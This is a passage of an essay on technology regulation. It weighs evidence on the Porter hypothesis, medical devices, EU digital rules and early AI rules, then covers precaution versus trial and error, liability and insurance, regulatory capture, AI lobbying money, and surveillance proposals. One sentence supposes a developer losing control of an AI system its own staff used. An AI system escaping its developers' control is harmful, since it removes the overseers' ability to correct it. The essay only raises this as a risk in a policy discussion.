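Suppose a firm spends $10 million to comply with a rule and, in doing so, invents a process that saves $4 million. This supports the weak version, but the firm is still $6 million worse off. If the process saved $12 million, it would support the strong version too.

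One objection to the strong version is that a firm would not need a law to make it save $12 million. Porter answers that managers overlook opportunities until something forces them to search. The first firm to meet a rule may also gain an advantage over its rivals, especially if other countries adopt the same rule later. A rule can lead to such savings or advantages, but it does not always do so.

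The evidence is much better for the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, that environmental regulation spurs innovation, than for the strong version, that it makes firms more competitive. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) reviewed two decades of research and found fairly clear support for the weak version but mixed results for the strong one. A later analysis of more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications most often found no statistically significant effect of environmental rules on productivity or competitiveness. This counts against both the strong version and the claim that such rules usually make firms uncompetitive.

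*Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, which pooled 58 papers, found that environmental rules generally increase green innovation, particularly when the rules are flexible. In the paint example, green innovation is the work of the four chemists on solvents. An increase in it does not show that the company invents more in total. But a rule on a dangerous technology may only need to change the direction of innovation. The world needed DuPont's substitutes for CFCs, for example, whether or not DuPont became more inventive overall.

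### Medical devices under lighter rules

The FDA, America's drug regulator, also oversees medical devices and puts them into three classes. Most Class III devices, which carry the highest risk, need clinical evidence before anyone can sell them, and approval costs a firm an average of $75 million. For Class II devices, a firm usually has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs about $24 million. Class I devices generally need only a registered factory. (The cost estimates come from a survey of mostly young companies.)

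Over the years the agency has moved some types of device into a lower class. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared these types with similar ones that stayed where they were, before and after each change:

| | From Class III to Class II | From Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Large increase | Modest increase |
| New firms | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Price of procedures using the device | Little change | Down 32% |
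| Serious harm to patients | No clear change, but a possible rise in hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61 to 71% |

When device types moved from Class III to Class II, patents and applications to sell new devices rose by 140 to 315%, and the new patents were more valuable. After the agency relaxed the rules for soft contact lenses in 1994, for example, one firm obtained a lens patent that Rogers values at $930 million. The least experienced firms increased their applications by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced, which supports a16z's complaint that regulation is hardest on newcomers.

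Such percentages can make small numbers look dramatic. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, puts the increase in new devices after a move to Class II at 2.3 a year, from a starting point of 0.5. That is still a large effect, but on a small number of products.

The fall in injuries after a move to Class I is more surprising. Rogers attributes it to legal liability. Firms that had met the Class II requirements could cite this as a defence when injured patients sued. In Class I they lost that defence, so they had more reason to make their products safe. Two findings fit this explanation. Large firms improved safety more than small ones, which can avoid paying large damages by going bankrupt. And safety did not change when the agency deregulated another group of devices in 2015, whose makers had no such defence to lose.

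In these cases, a rule that applied after harm partly replaced one that applied before it. To make liability work better for small firms, Rogers suggests requiring them to buy insurance, because insurers would charge more for dangerous products and could insist on precautions.

The age of a technology also matters. Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II does not worsen safety once doctors have used that type of device for about 30 years. For a move from Class II to Class I, the estimate is 63 years. Both estimates are rough, and with another measure of harm, the effect of moving from Class II to Class I shows no clear link to age. But the reasoning is plausible, because regulators can relax the rules once they know how a product fails.

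The agency chose only established types of device that it thought could be regulated less strictly. The results are therefore good evidence for reviewing old rules, but they do not show that skipping the original tests would have been safe. Strict review of new devices also has drawbacks. The Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports Ariel Stern's finding that a novel device spends 34% longer in approval than the first product to follow it. The delay costs the pioneer about 7% of its expected revenue, which gives firms a reason to imitate instead of going first.

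### Why Europe has so few technology giants

Europe regulates digital companies more strictly than the United States and has far fewer successful ones. European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, against 73% for American ones. Many people infer that regulation is to blame. The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that four other differences explain most of the gap:

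- Languages, cultures and national laws still divide the European market, so a start-up cannot easily expand across it.
- European start-ups depend more on bank loans than on venture capital, and banks avoid risky projects.
- European bankruptcy laws punish failure more severely, which discourages people from starting companies.
- The EU lacks an active policy for attracting skilled immigrants.

The dates support part of this argument. Amazon, Google and Facebook were already large when the GDPR took effect in 2018, so it cannot be why they began in America. But Europe had adopted a privacy directive in 1995, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that if the whole world had followed it strictly, Facebook, Gmail and Amazon might never have existed. Anupam Chander similarly credits the rise of America's internet companies to its weak privacy rules and its laws protecting websites from liability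 for what users post.

Comparing two economies at a single point in time cannot show how much each of these causes matters, because all of them differ at once. Comparing changes over time is more informative. Jian Jia and colleagues found that after the GDPR took effect in 2018, venture investment in young EU technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones. They measured only the short-run effect, but it is hard to attribute to bankruptcy law or language, which did not change that year.

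Bradford accepts that the GDPR has been costly, especially for small firms. The largest American companies had spent about $7.8 billion on compliance by the time the law took effect. But Bradford argues that these costs do not explain the whole gap, and that privacy rules can also lead to profitable inventions. In 2021 Apple began asking iPhone users whether they wanted other companies' apps to track them. The change improved privacy and increased Apple's advertising revenue, but cost Meta billions of dollars a year. It is less clear that the industry as a whole became more inventive.

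Optimists can also point out that three of Bradford's four causes are largely matters of law: conflicting national rules, harsh bankruptcy courts and visa restrictions. Bradford therefore makes a reasonable case that *digital* regulation is not Europe's main problem, but not that European regulation in general is harmless. The argument is most useful to supporters of selective restraint, who could use it to argue for keeping a few strict rules for dangerous technologies and removing many of the others.

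### Early evidence on AI rules

The figures people quote about AI rules are mostly weaker evidence than those on French firms or medical devices. Some are forecasts rather than records of what companies have spent. A 2021 study for the European Commission predicted that a company without a quality-control system would have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up under the EU's AI Act, which would matter to a small start-up but not to Google.

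Delayed products are easier to observe. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until March 2025, after a dispute with privacy regulators. Apple's AI features reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones about five months later. Apple had blamed EU competition law, although it was also still adding European languages. Neither delay was a measured effect of the AI Act. Both postponed the *use* of AI in Europe, while people elsewhere could already use the products.

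In spring 2023, Italy's privacy regulator made OpenAI's ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks, which created something close to a natural experiment. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian programmers with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. More Italians also began using tools that get around internet blocks. Because the ban was easy to evade, the study is weak evidence about the effects of a rule that people cannot avoid.

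Evidence on the other side has similar weaknesses. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the choice between innovation and regulation largely illusory. It cites a British "sandbox", a scheme in which financial companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The sandbox reportedly cut approval time by 40%, and companies that completed it received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the regulator chose which companies to admit, and investors may have preferred those companies anyway. The faster approvals are better evidence that regulators can reduce the burden of a rule without abolishing it.

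*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) argues that the AI Act's rules, which are stricter for riskier uses, can give companies a competitive advantage. This claim applies the strong Porter hypothesis to AI and would need the same kind of evidence. The paper also cites the Draghi report on Europe's economy, which warns that excessive regulation may make the EU less competitive. Neither claim is a measured result, and a convincing study would compare similar AI companies that did and did not have to follow a rule, counting both the harms the rule prevented and the products it delayed.

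### Harms too rare to appear in the data

All these studies concern ordinary regulation and mostly ordinary harms. Injuries from medical devices happen often enough for researchers to count them before and after a change in the rules. The worst harms from nuclear power are much rarer, which is one reason the dispute over its regulation is mainly about costs.

Suppose a technology has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would kill 10 million people, and a rule halves that chance. The rule saves an average of 5,000 lives a year. Even without the rule, there is a 98% chance of no disaster in 20 years, so researchers who compared 20 years with the rule and 20 years without it would probably see no disaster in either period. They would find that the rule had reduced innovation, but they would find no evidence that it had saved lives.

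The studies still help estimate what restraint might cost. The French labour rules cost at least 2.2% of consumption, and a rule about one dangerous technology might cost much less. On Jones's figures, a 1% yearly chance of everyone dying is about as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so a rule that cost 2.2% would be worthwhile if it reduced that chance by about 0.4 percentage points. Past accidents cannot show whether a rule would do so, because the event it is meant to prevent has never happened.

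## Acting before or after harm is known

Waiting for proof of harm makes a technology harder to change, because people come to depend on it in the meantime. David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are clear, change has become slow and expensive. Scholars call this the *Collingridge dilemma*.

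When leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, fuel companies could still have chosen another additive, such as alcohol. By the time regulators began to remove the lead in the 1970s, refineries and tens of millions of engines depended on it, and the phase-out for road vehicles lasted until 1996. Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that one scientist, Robert Kehoe, dominated lead research in the 1930s and that his findings led to a mistaken safety limit.

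However, governments sometimes delay action even when there is evidence of harm. Several workers who made the lead additive died of poisoning in 1924. Bobbert (2025), in *Environmental damage, climate change and the precautionary principle from an ethical perspective*, dates the first credible warnings about asbestos to 1898, decades before governments acted on them.

By the time regulators know which controls they want, groups with an interest in keeping the technology resist them, according to the law article *Social Control of Technological Risks*. AI may already be reaching this stage in some industries. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to America's critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

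Collingridge himself advised choosing technologies that are cheap to correct and keeping alternatives available. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units and heavy capital costs, such as nuclear power stations and the space shuttle. Suppose a utility can build one power station for $10 billion or 100 small ones for $11 billion (the figures are invented). If nobody turns out to need the electricity, the utility loses $10 billion on the large station, but it could stop after 20 small ones and lose $2.2 billion. The small stations cost less on average if the chance of such a mistake is above about 11%.

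By this standard, AI is only partly flexible. A developer can replace a faulty model on its own servers within hours, but its customers may have reorganised their work around the model, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

### Weak and strong precaution

Precaution means acting while the evidence is still poor. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes a weak and a strong version. The weak version, from the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The strong version comes from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

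Suppose one study in rats links a new sweetener to cancer, and another finds no link. Under the weak version, regulators may restrict the sweetener without waiting for a third study if the restriction is worth its cost. Under the strong version, nobody may sell the sweetener until the manufacturer shows that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. If regulators ban the sweetener, some people will eat more sugar and develop diabetes. Nobody has proved the ban safe either, so the strong version forbids both selling the sweetener and banning it.

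Defenders reply that Sunstein's argument wrongly assumes that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the two sets of risks often differ greatly. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, also values the strong version because it makes firms research the dangers of their own products. Sunstein's objection is convincing against strong precaution as a rule for everything, but much weaker against applying it to a short list of technologies such as mirror life, where abstaining means giving up almost nothing.

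Sunstein calls the weak version of the precautionary principle trivial because nobody demands absolute proof before acting, but the history of asbestos suggests that some people do. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that the weak version rules out some ways of making decisions. A regulator who follows it cannot insist on a cost-benefit analysis that needs exact probabilities when nobody has them.

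Some philosophers have tried to make precaution more exact with the *maximin* rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own, this rule is too cautious. If one option brings either 7 or 6 and another brings either 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that it should apply only under four conditions:

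- Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
- People care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable results.
- Those results are realistic.

Mirror life comes close to meeting all four conditions. Superintelligence fails the second for anyone who hopes it will cure a fatal disease, so Gardiner's rule cannot settle the argument between Bostrom and his critics.

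### Whether precaution began as a campaign against nuclear power

The precautionary principle appears to have begun as a response to pollution. IISD's *The Precautionary Principle* traces the idea to Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969, which reversed the burden of proof for environmentally hazardous activities. Andreessen claims in his manifesto that the principle's original purpose was to stop the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power, but Sweden opened 12 large reactors between 1972 and 1985.

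The term "precautionary principle" comes from the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*. In *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, Aronson finds the idea in West German clean-air laws of the 1960s and 1970s, and in English documents from 1982. The West German government's first environmental programme, in 1971, already called for preventing damage through precaution and planning. The government can hardly have meant to stop nuclear power, because the country built 32 commercial reactors between 1962 and 1989.

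In 1978 West Germany's constitutional court applied precaution to a nuclear plant at Kalkar. According to Kersten's *A Farewell to Residual Risk?* (2012), the court allowed such plants if they used the best available protection against hazards, and it told citizens to tolerate the small remaining risk. Precaution against air pollution even helped the nuclear industry. Boehmer-Christiansen's *Environmentalism and Nuclear Power* (1992) describes how German policy linked cuts in acid emissions from power stations to the protection of nuclear power.

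Andreessen has a better case about Germany's response to the Fukushima accident in 2011. The German parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the country's reactors by the end of 2022, though the government's ethics commission accepted that the accident had changed people's perception of the risks and not the risks themselves. Coal replaced much of the lost electricity, and the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the resulting air pollution killed about 1,100 more people a year. The OECD argues that real precaution about nuclear power has to include the risks of the energy sources that would replace it, and by that standard it was not cautious to close the reactors before the coal plants.

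### Learning from mistakes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted *anticipation*, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with *resilience*, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear and learn from them. He argued that demanding proof of safety before a trial prevents the trials that could supply that proof. The same activity also often brings both safety and danger. For example, a heart attack is more likely during a run than at rest, but regular runners have fewer heart attacks overall.

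Suppose a town faces ten equally likely disasters and will suffer one of them. It can afford either complete protection against a single disaster or a good emergency service that halves the damage from any of them. The protection would reduce the expected damage by 10%, and the emergency service would reduce it by 50%. But if the town could predict the disaster with more than 50% confidence, protecting against it would be better. Wildavsky similarly accepted anticipation for dangers that people can predict well and know how to prevent.

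The philosopher Max More proposed a *proactionary principle* in 2004 as an alternative to precaution. He argued that anyone who wants a restriction should count the benefits it would prevent, judge the risks by science instead of popular fear, and keep the restriction in proportion to the likely harm. More gives priority to irreversible harms over temporary ones, but also to well-established threats over uncertain ones. His principle therefore gives no clear answer about a threat that is both irreversible and uncertain, as many people think AI is.

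Wildavsky, More and Thierer, who advocates permissionless innovation, all rely on people's ability to correct their errors. People can do this only if they survive the errors, notice them in time and can trace them to a cause. MIRI doubts that people would survive errors with advanced AI.

Errors are hard to notice in time when harm is slow and adoption is fast. Suppose a product makes people ill after five years, and it has 1,000 users in its first year, with the number doubling every year. When the first users fall ill, 32,000 people are using it.

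Harm is easiest to trace to its cause when it is unusual. Doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects about four years after it went on sale, largely because the defects were rare. The painkiller Vioxx, which Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, caused heart attacks, which are common, so no doctor could tell which patients it had harmed. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. An AI system that gave slightly worse medical advice to millions of people could do similar damage without anyone noticing a pattern.

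### Tools for acting early and late

Governments can choose among several tools, which act at different times and fail for different reasons:

| Tool | When it acts | What it depends on | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before release | Tests that reveal the harm | It delays good products and misses harms that nobody tested for |
| Staged release | As the number of users grows | Harm that appears early and on a small scale | Slow, rare or immediately catastrophic harm |
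| Reporting duties | During development and use | Honest reports, and someone who can act on them | Developers who miss or hide problems |
| Liability | After harm | A traceable cause and a firm that can pay | Damage greater than the firm's assets |
| Insurance | Premiums before harm, payment after it | Enough data to estimate the risk | New or enormous risks |

Staged release is a compromise between precaution and trial and error, but a small trial can miss a serious problem. If a product badly harms one user in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 users has a 5% chance of revealing no cases. If 100 million people then used the product, it would badly harm about 100,000 of them.

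Reporting duties let regulators learn about problems without delaying a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Illinois will also require developers to hire independent auditors, which should make problems harder to hide.

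Liability leaves developers free to decide how to prevent harm, and the evidence on medical devices suggests that it can work well. But a firm that could never pay for its worst possible accident may skip worthwhile precautions. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that would do $500 billion of damage. Safety equipment costing $500 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $2.5 billion of expected damage a year. But the firm can lose at most $10 billion, so it will not buy the equipment, which would reduce its own expected losses by only $50 million a year.

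Compulsory insurance could correct this. A fair premium for full cover would be $5 billion a year without the equipment and $2.5 billion with it, so the firm would buy the equipment. But the premium could also close a firm that society would be better off keeping. If the firm earned $1 billion a year from a product worth $20 billion a year to its customers, it could not afford even the lower premium, although the product's benefits would far exceed the expected damage. O'Riordan and Cameron (1994), in *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle*, similarly warn that strict liability for unforeseen damage, combined with a duty to prove safety, could "throttle invention", though they think it could also encourage creative solutions.

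Insurers may also refuse to cover the largest risks. American nuclear operators share a scheme that pays up to about $16 billion for an accident, and Congress would have to decide who paid for anything beyond that. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima accident would cost about $190 billion.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested a way for courts to act before a catastrophe. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of that disaster. If the same flaw caused 1,000 small incidents for every $500 billion disaster, an extra $500 million per incident would cover the expected damage. This works only if smaller incidents usually occur as warnings before disasters.

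### How much time AI leaves for correction

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) defend resilience in AI policy in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of human and organisational change will determine how fast its effects arrive. They criticise AI executives for neglecting this, and note that some of the industry's harshest critics neglect it too and so concentrate on slowing AI itself. They also criticise people who want to preserve existing institutions unchanged. They accept, for example, that clinical trials would hold up drugs designed by AI, but ask how to make the trials faster.

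Slow adoption gives people more time to notice mistakes in how companies, schools or courts use AI. But some harms do not depend on wide adoption. A single group could use an AI model to make a pathogen, or a developer could lose control of a system that only its own staff had used. Slow institutions would then hinder the response, because clinical trials delay vaccines as well as other drugs.

Resilience also takes preparation, which means spending money before any harm occurs. A hospital that waits for an epidemic before it orders masks will probably be too late. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, though this may be changing. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to make society more resilient as AI spreads.

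People who expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors that then do the same, doubt there will be time to correct mistakes. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI advances from outperforming the best programmers to superintelligence in less than a year. If some measure of AI's abilities doubles every year, it will grow fourfold in the two years it might take to notice a serious flaw and agree on a remedy. If it doubles every three months, it will grow 256-fold in that time, and the remedy may no longer work.

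Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously but doubt the usual evidence for it. Most tests of whether AI can do AI research use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. In their own first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. They plan to repeat the tests with better models. AI might still speed up research a great deal by doing only the parts that are easy to check.

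People can want to slow AI down without believing in an intelligence explosion. The economist John Quiggin (2023) finds the apocalyptic scenarios unconvincing but has seen no clear argument that they cannot happen. He would therefore prefer to slow AI down, if possible, and try to understand its consequences before they become irreversible.

A government unsure whom to believe could require approval only once there is evidence of recursive self-improvement. Developers would report how much of their research AI did without human help, and would need permission to continue once that share passed a threshold. The rule would delay very little if Kapoor and colleagues are right, because developers would take a long time to reach the threshold. If they are wrong, it would apply while there was still time to respond, as would Amodei's proposed waiting period. Developers close to the threshold would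 have a strong reason to under-report, so the government would need inspectors with access to their internal work.

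## The dangers of giving someone the power to restrain

Inspectors who can enter an AI company and halt its research have power over the company, and so does whoever controls the inspectors. Companies might gain that control and use it to keep out competitors, or a government might use it to stay in office. Economists have studied the danger from companies closely, while most of the evidence about the danger from governments comes from political history.

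### How an industry comes to control its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the standard explanation of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled the routes American airlines could fly and had not let in a new major airline since 1938.

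Regulatory capture happens because each firm has much more at stake than each customer does. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year and splits the $100 million equally among ten firms. No customer would gain from spending an hour fighting the rule, but each firm would gain from spending up to $10 million a year to keep it. The firms also employ most of the experts on their industry, so officials depend on them for information and may hope to work for them later.

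Regulatory capture is not inevitable, though. In 1978 Congress voted to end the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over airline routes and fares, although most large airlines objected. Capture can also make rules too weak. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to design regulators carefully, but not always a reason to have fewer rules.

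### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how rules that serve private interests can win public support. His example was the laws that stopped American shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal liquor while the shops were closed. The Baptists' moral argument gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for laws that also made money for the bootleggers.

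Andreessen (2023) applied this to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a few months before his manifesto. Fortune (2023) retells his version, which is about nationwide Prohibition. In his account, the Baptists of AI sincerely fear it, while the Bootleggers are executives who would profit from rules. He predicts that "the problem with the Bootleggers is that they win" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). They would end up with "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023), protected from competition by start-ups and free software.

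Yandle's idea helps explain how a bad rule can pass, but a good rule can also have greedy supporters. DuPont backed limits on CFCs expecting to sell substitutes, yet the ozone layer is recovering. Andreessen also suggests that anyone paid to warn about AI is probably a Bootlegger. By that standard, an investor in AI start-ups who campaigns against regulating them is probably one too. A rule's merit depends on whether it reduces the danger and whether another rule could do so with less harm to newcomers.

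### Why fixed costs favour large firms

A rule harms newcomers most when it costs every firm the same amount. Suppose each AI company must pay $10 million a year for a safety audit (the figures here are invented). A company with 100 million subscribers pays 10 cents per subscriber, while one with 200,000 pays $50. If both earn a profit of $30 per subscriber before the audit, the small company now loses $20 on each and closes.

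The large company may even gain from the rule. If two such small companies close and their 400,000 subscribers move to the large one, it earns another $12 million, which more than pays for its audit. It would then have a reason to lobby for audits even if they did not improve safety.

Europe's privacy law made the market for website technology more concentrated, at least for a time. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that in the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, including Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

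Exempting companies with fewer than a million subscribers would save the small firms in the example, and the large firm would have nothing to gain from the rule. A fee proportional to revenue would also help. But an exemption gives companies a reason to stay small, as French labour law does, and it would be unsafe if a small company could build a catastrophic model.

### The money on both sides

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on politics, but not all for the same cause. Two networks of super PACs campaigned on AI in the 2026 midterms. Super PACs are American committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Most of the figures below come from the *Leading the Future* and *Public First* pages of Citation Needed, where the writer Molly White tracks official filings.

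| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and a national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million together) | Anthropic ($20 million to an affiliated nonprofit); Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Election spending | $37.6 million | At least $23.3 million |

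Companies are sometimes divided internally too. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave Public First more than $2 million, so some OpenAI employees were paying to oppose a campaign their company's president funded.

The public figures are incomplete. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. White's tracker shows only $80.8 million in the super PACs' filings. Both networks have affiliated nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred Public First's nonprofit from spending its gifts on elections. Those gifts can still free the nonprofit's other money for that purpose.

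The most expensive fight was over one seat in New York. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

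Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than they spent on any other competitive race. She lost in November to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost.

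Election results may understate the influence of this money, because politicians can change their votes to avoid becoming a target. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, the model for Leading the Future, got much of their power in Congress from politicians' fear of being targeted. Their defeats in November should weaken that fear.

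Companies also pay lobbyists to influence politicians directly. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same months. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That overlooks Public First and Anthropic's own lobbying. The Norwegian article *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* (Digi.no) reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, against OpenAI's $2.22 million. Lobbying reports list the subjects a company raised but not which side it took, so nobody can divide the totals neatly into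 money for and against regulation.

AI safety advocates and their opponents accuse each other of buying public opinion. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets and found that accounts linked to Leading the Future, a16z and the White House had helped spread the claim that fear of AI is a paid campaign. Johnston, who sympathises with the safety advocates, accepts that many of them have rich backers too.

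The largest known election donations came from people who want lighter rules. This spending doesn't fit well with the usual account of regulatory capture, in which established firms pay for rules that keep out newcomers. Capture could instead take the form of a weak national law that overrides stronger state laws.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom's remedies for a vulnerable world, in which some technology devastates civilisation by default, would require far more power than any AI regulator has. If an invention let almost anyone kill millions, Bostrom argues, full protection would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", perhaps in place before the invention existed. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would search the recordings for signs of weapon-making, and officers would check whatever it flagged. Every country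 would have to take part, since attackers could prepare in any that refused. To stop states from destroying each other, he suggests much stronger global governance.

Bostrom offers these ideas as considerations to weigh against others and accepts that such powers could help a despot. But even an honest government would find it hard to use these powers fairly. Suppose 800 of the world's eight billion people would carry out an attack, and the AI flags all of them along with one innocent person in 100,000. It would flag 80,000 innocent people, and only about 1% of the people flagged would be attackers.

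Bostrom mentions locking up anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city as one of the extreme measures a world without complete surveillance might try. Such a government could imprison up to 99 innocent people for every attacker. If each attack would kill a million people, some voters might accept that. But the government could also jail people for crimes they had not committed, based on predictions that outsiders could not check, and it could easily include its opponents.

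### When the state is the danger

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and progress, replies to Bostrom that states have caused the disasters closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the death of 15% of humanity. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's. Many of the worst killings happened inside countries, so a world state could still commit them even though it would have no foreign enemies.

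Tabarrok also doubts that such a state would keep to its task. It would have to crush dissent to stay in power, and would be tempted to block any invention that threatened its rulers, including inventions that could protect against other dangers. It would also need nuclear weapons and very capable AI for itself. Groups with narrow interests would compete to control it. Existing governments fail at easier problems, for example by subsidising fossil fuels.

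This is a strong objection to a world state, but there is less historical evidence of what individuals would do with the same weapons, because until now only states have had them. Tabarrok himself accepts that modest international policing of the most dangerous technologies could help, and gives nuclear weapons as an example.

The economist Bryan Caplan worries about how long a tyranny could last. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he points out that totalitarian regimes have usually softened after their leader died, after they lost a war, or after their supporters lost faith on seeing how much better their neighbours lived. A world government would have no neighbours to fight or be compared with, and new technology could help it watch its officials and keep its leader alive.

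Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a worldwide totalitarian government emerging within 1,000 years and lasting at least another 1,000. He put the chance at 25% if a world government formed and at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decrease. On those guesses, a world government that removed a 10% chance of devastation would add a roughly 25% chance of lasting tyranny. It would be worth having only if devastation were at least two and a half times as bad as the tyranny, but Caplan suggests that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. The numbers are very uncertain, and a world government with narrow powers might be much safer than the average one.

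Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, fears that people would hand over this power willingly. In four lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he used the biblical Antichrist as a model for a tyrant who wins control of a world state. The tyrant does this by constantly warning of catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an AI disaster, and promising peace and safety. Thiel doesn't deny that these catastrophes are possible.

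Governments have used fear to gain power. After an assassin killed President Sadat in 1981, Egypt declared a state of emergency that lasted 31 years. But eight decades of fear about nuclear war have not produced a world state. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and its most dangerous nuclear plants, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, and countries eventually settled for inspectors. Fear of catastrophe may make a world state more likely, but rivalry between great powers has worked strongly against it.

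### Power without rules

Leaving a technology unregulated can also concentrate power. Andreessen writes in his manifesto, on a16z's website, that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels." They often do, but any fixed cost, like that of the safety audit, is lower per user for a larger company, and training an AI model is a very large fixed cost. If a model costs $10 billion to train, a company with a billion users spends $10 on each, while a rival with 10 million users spends $1,000. A $10 million audit would add only one cent per user for the larger company and one dollar for the smaller. Regulation therefore accounts for little of the advantage that size gives companies training the largest models. It matters much more to start-ups that build products on other companies' models.

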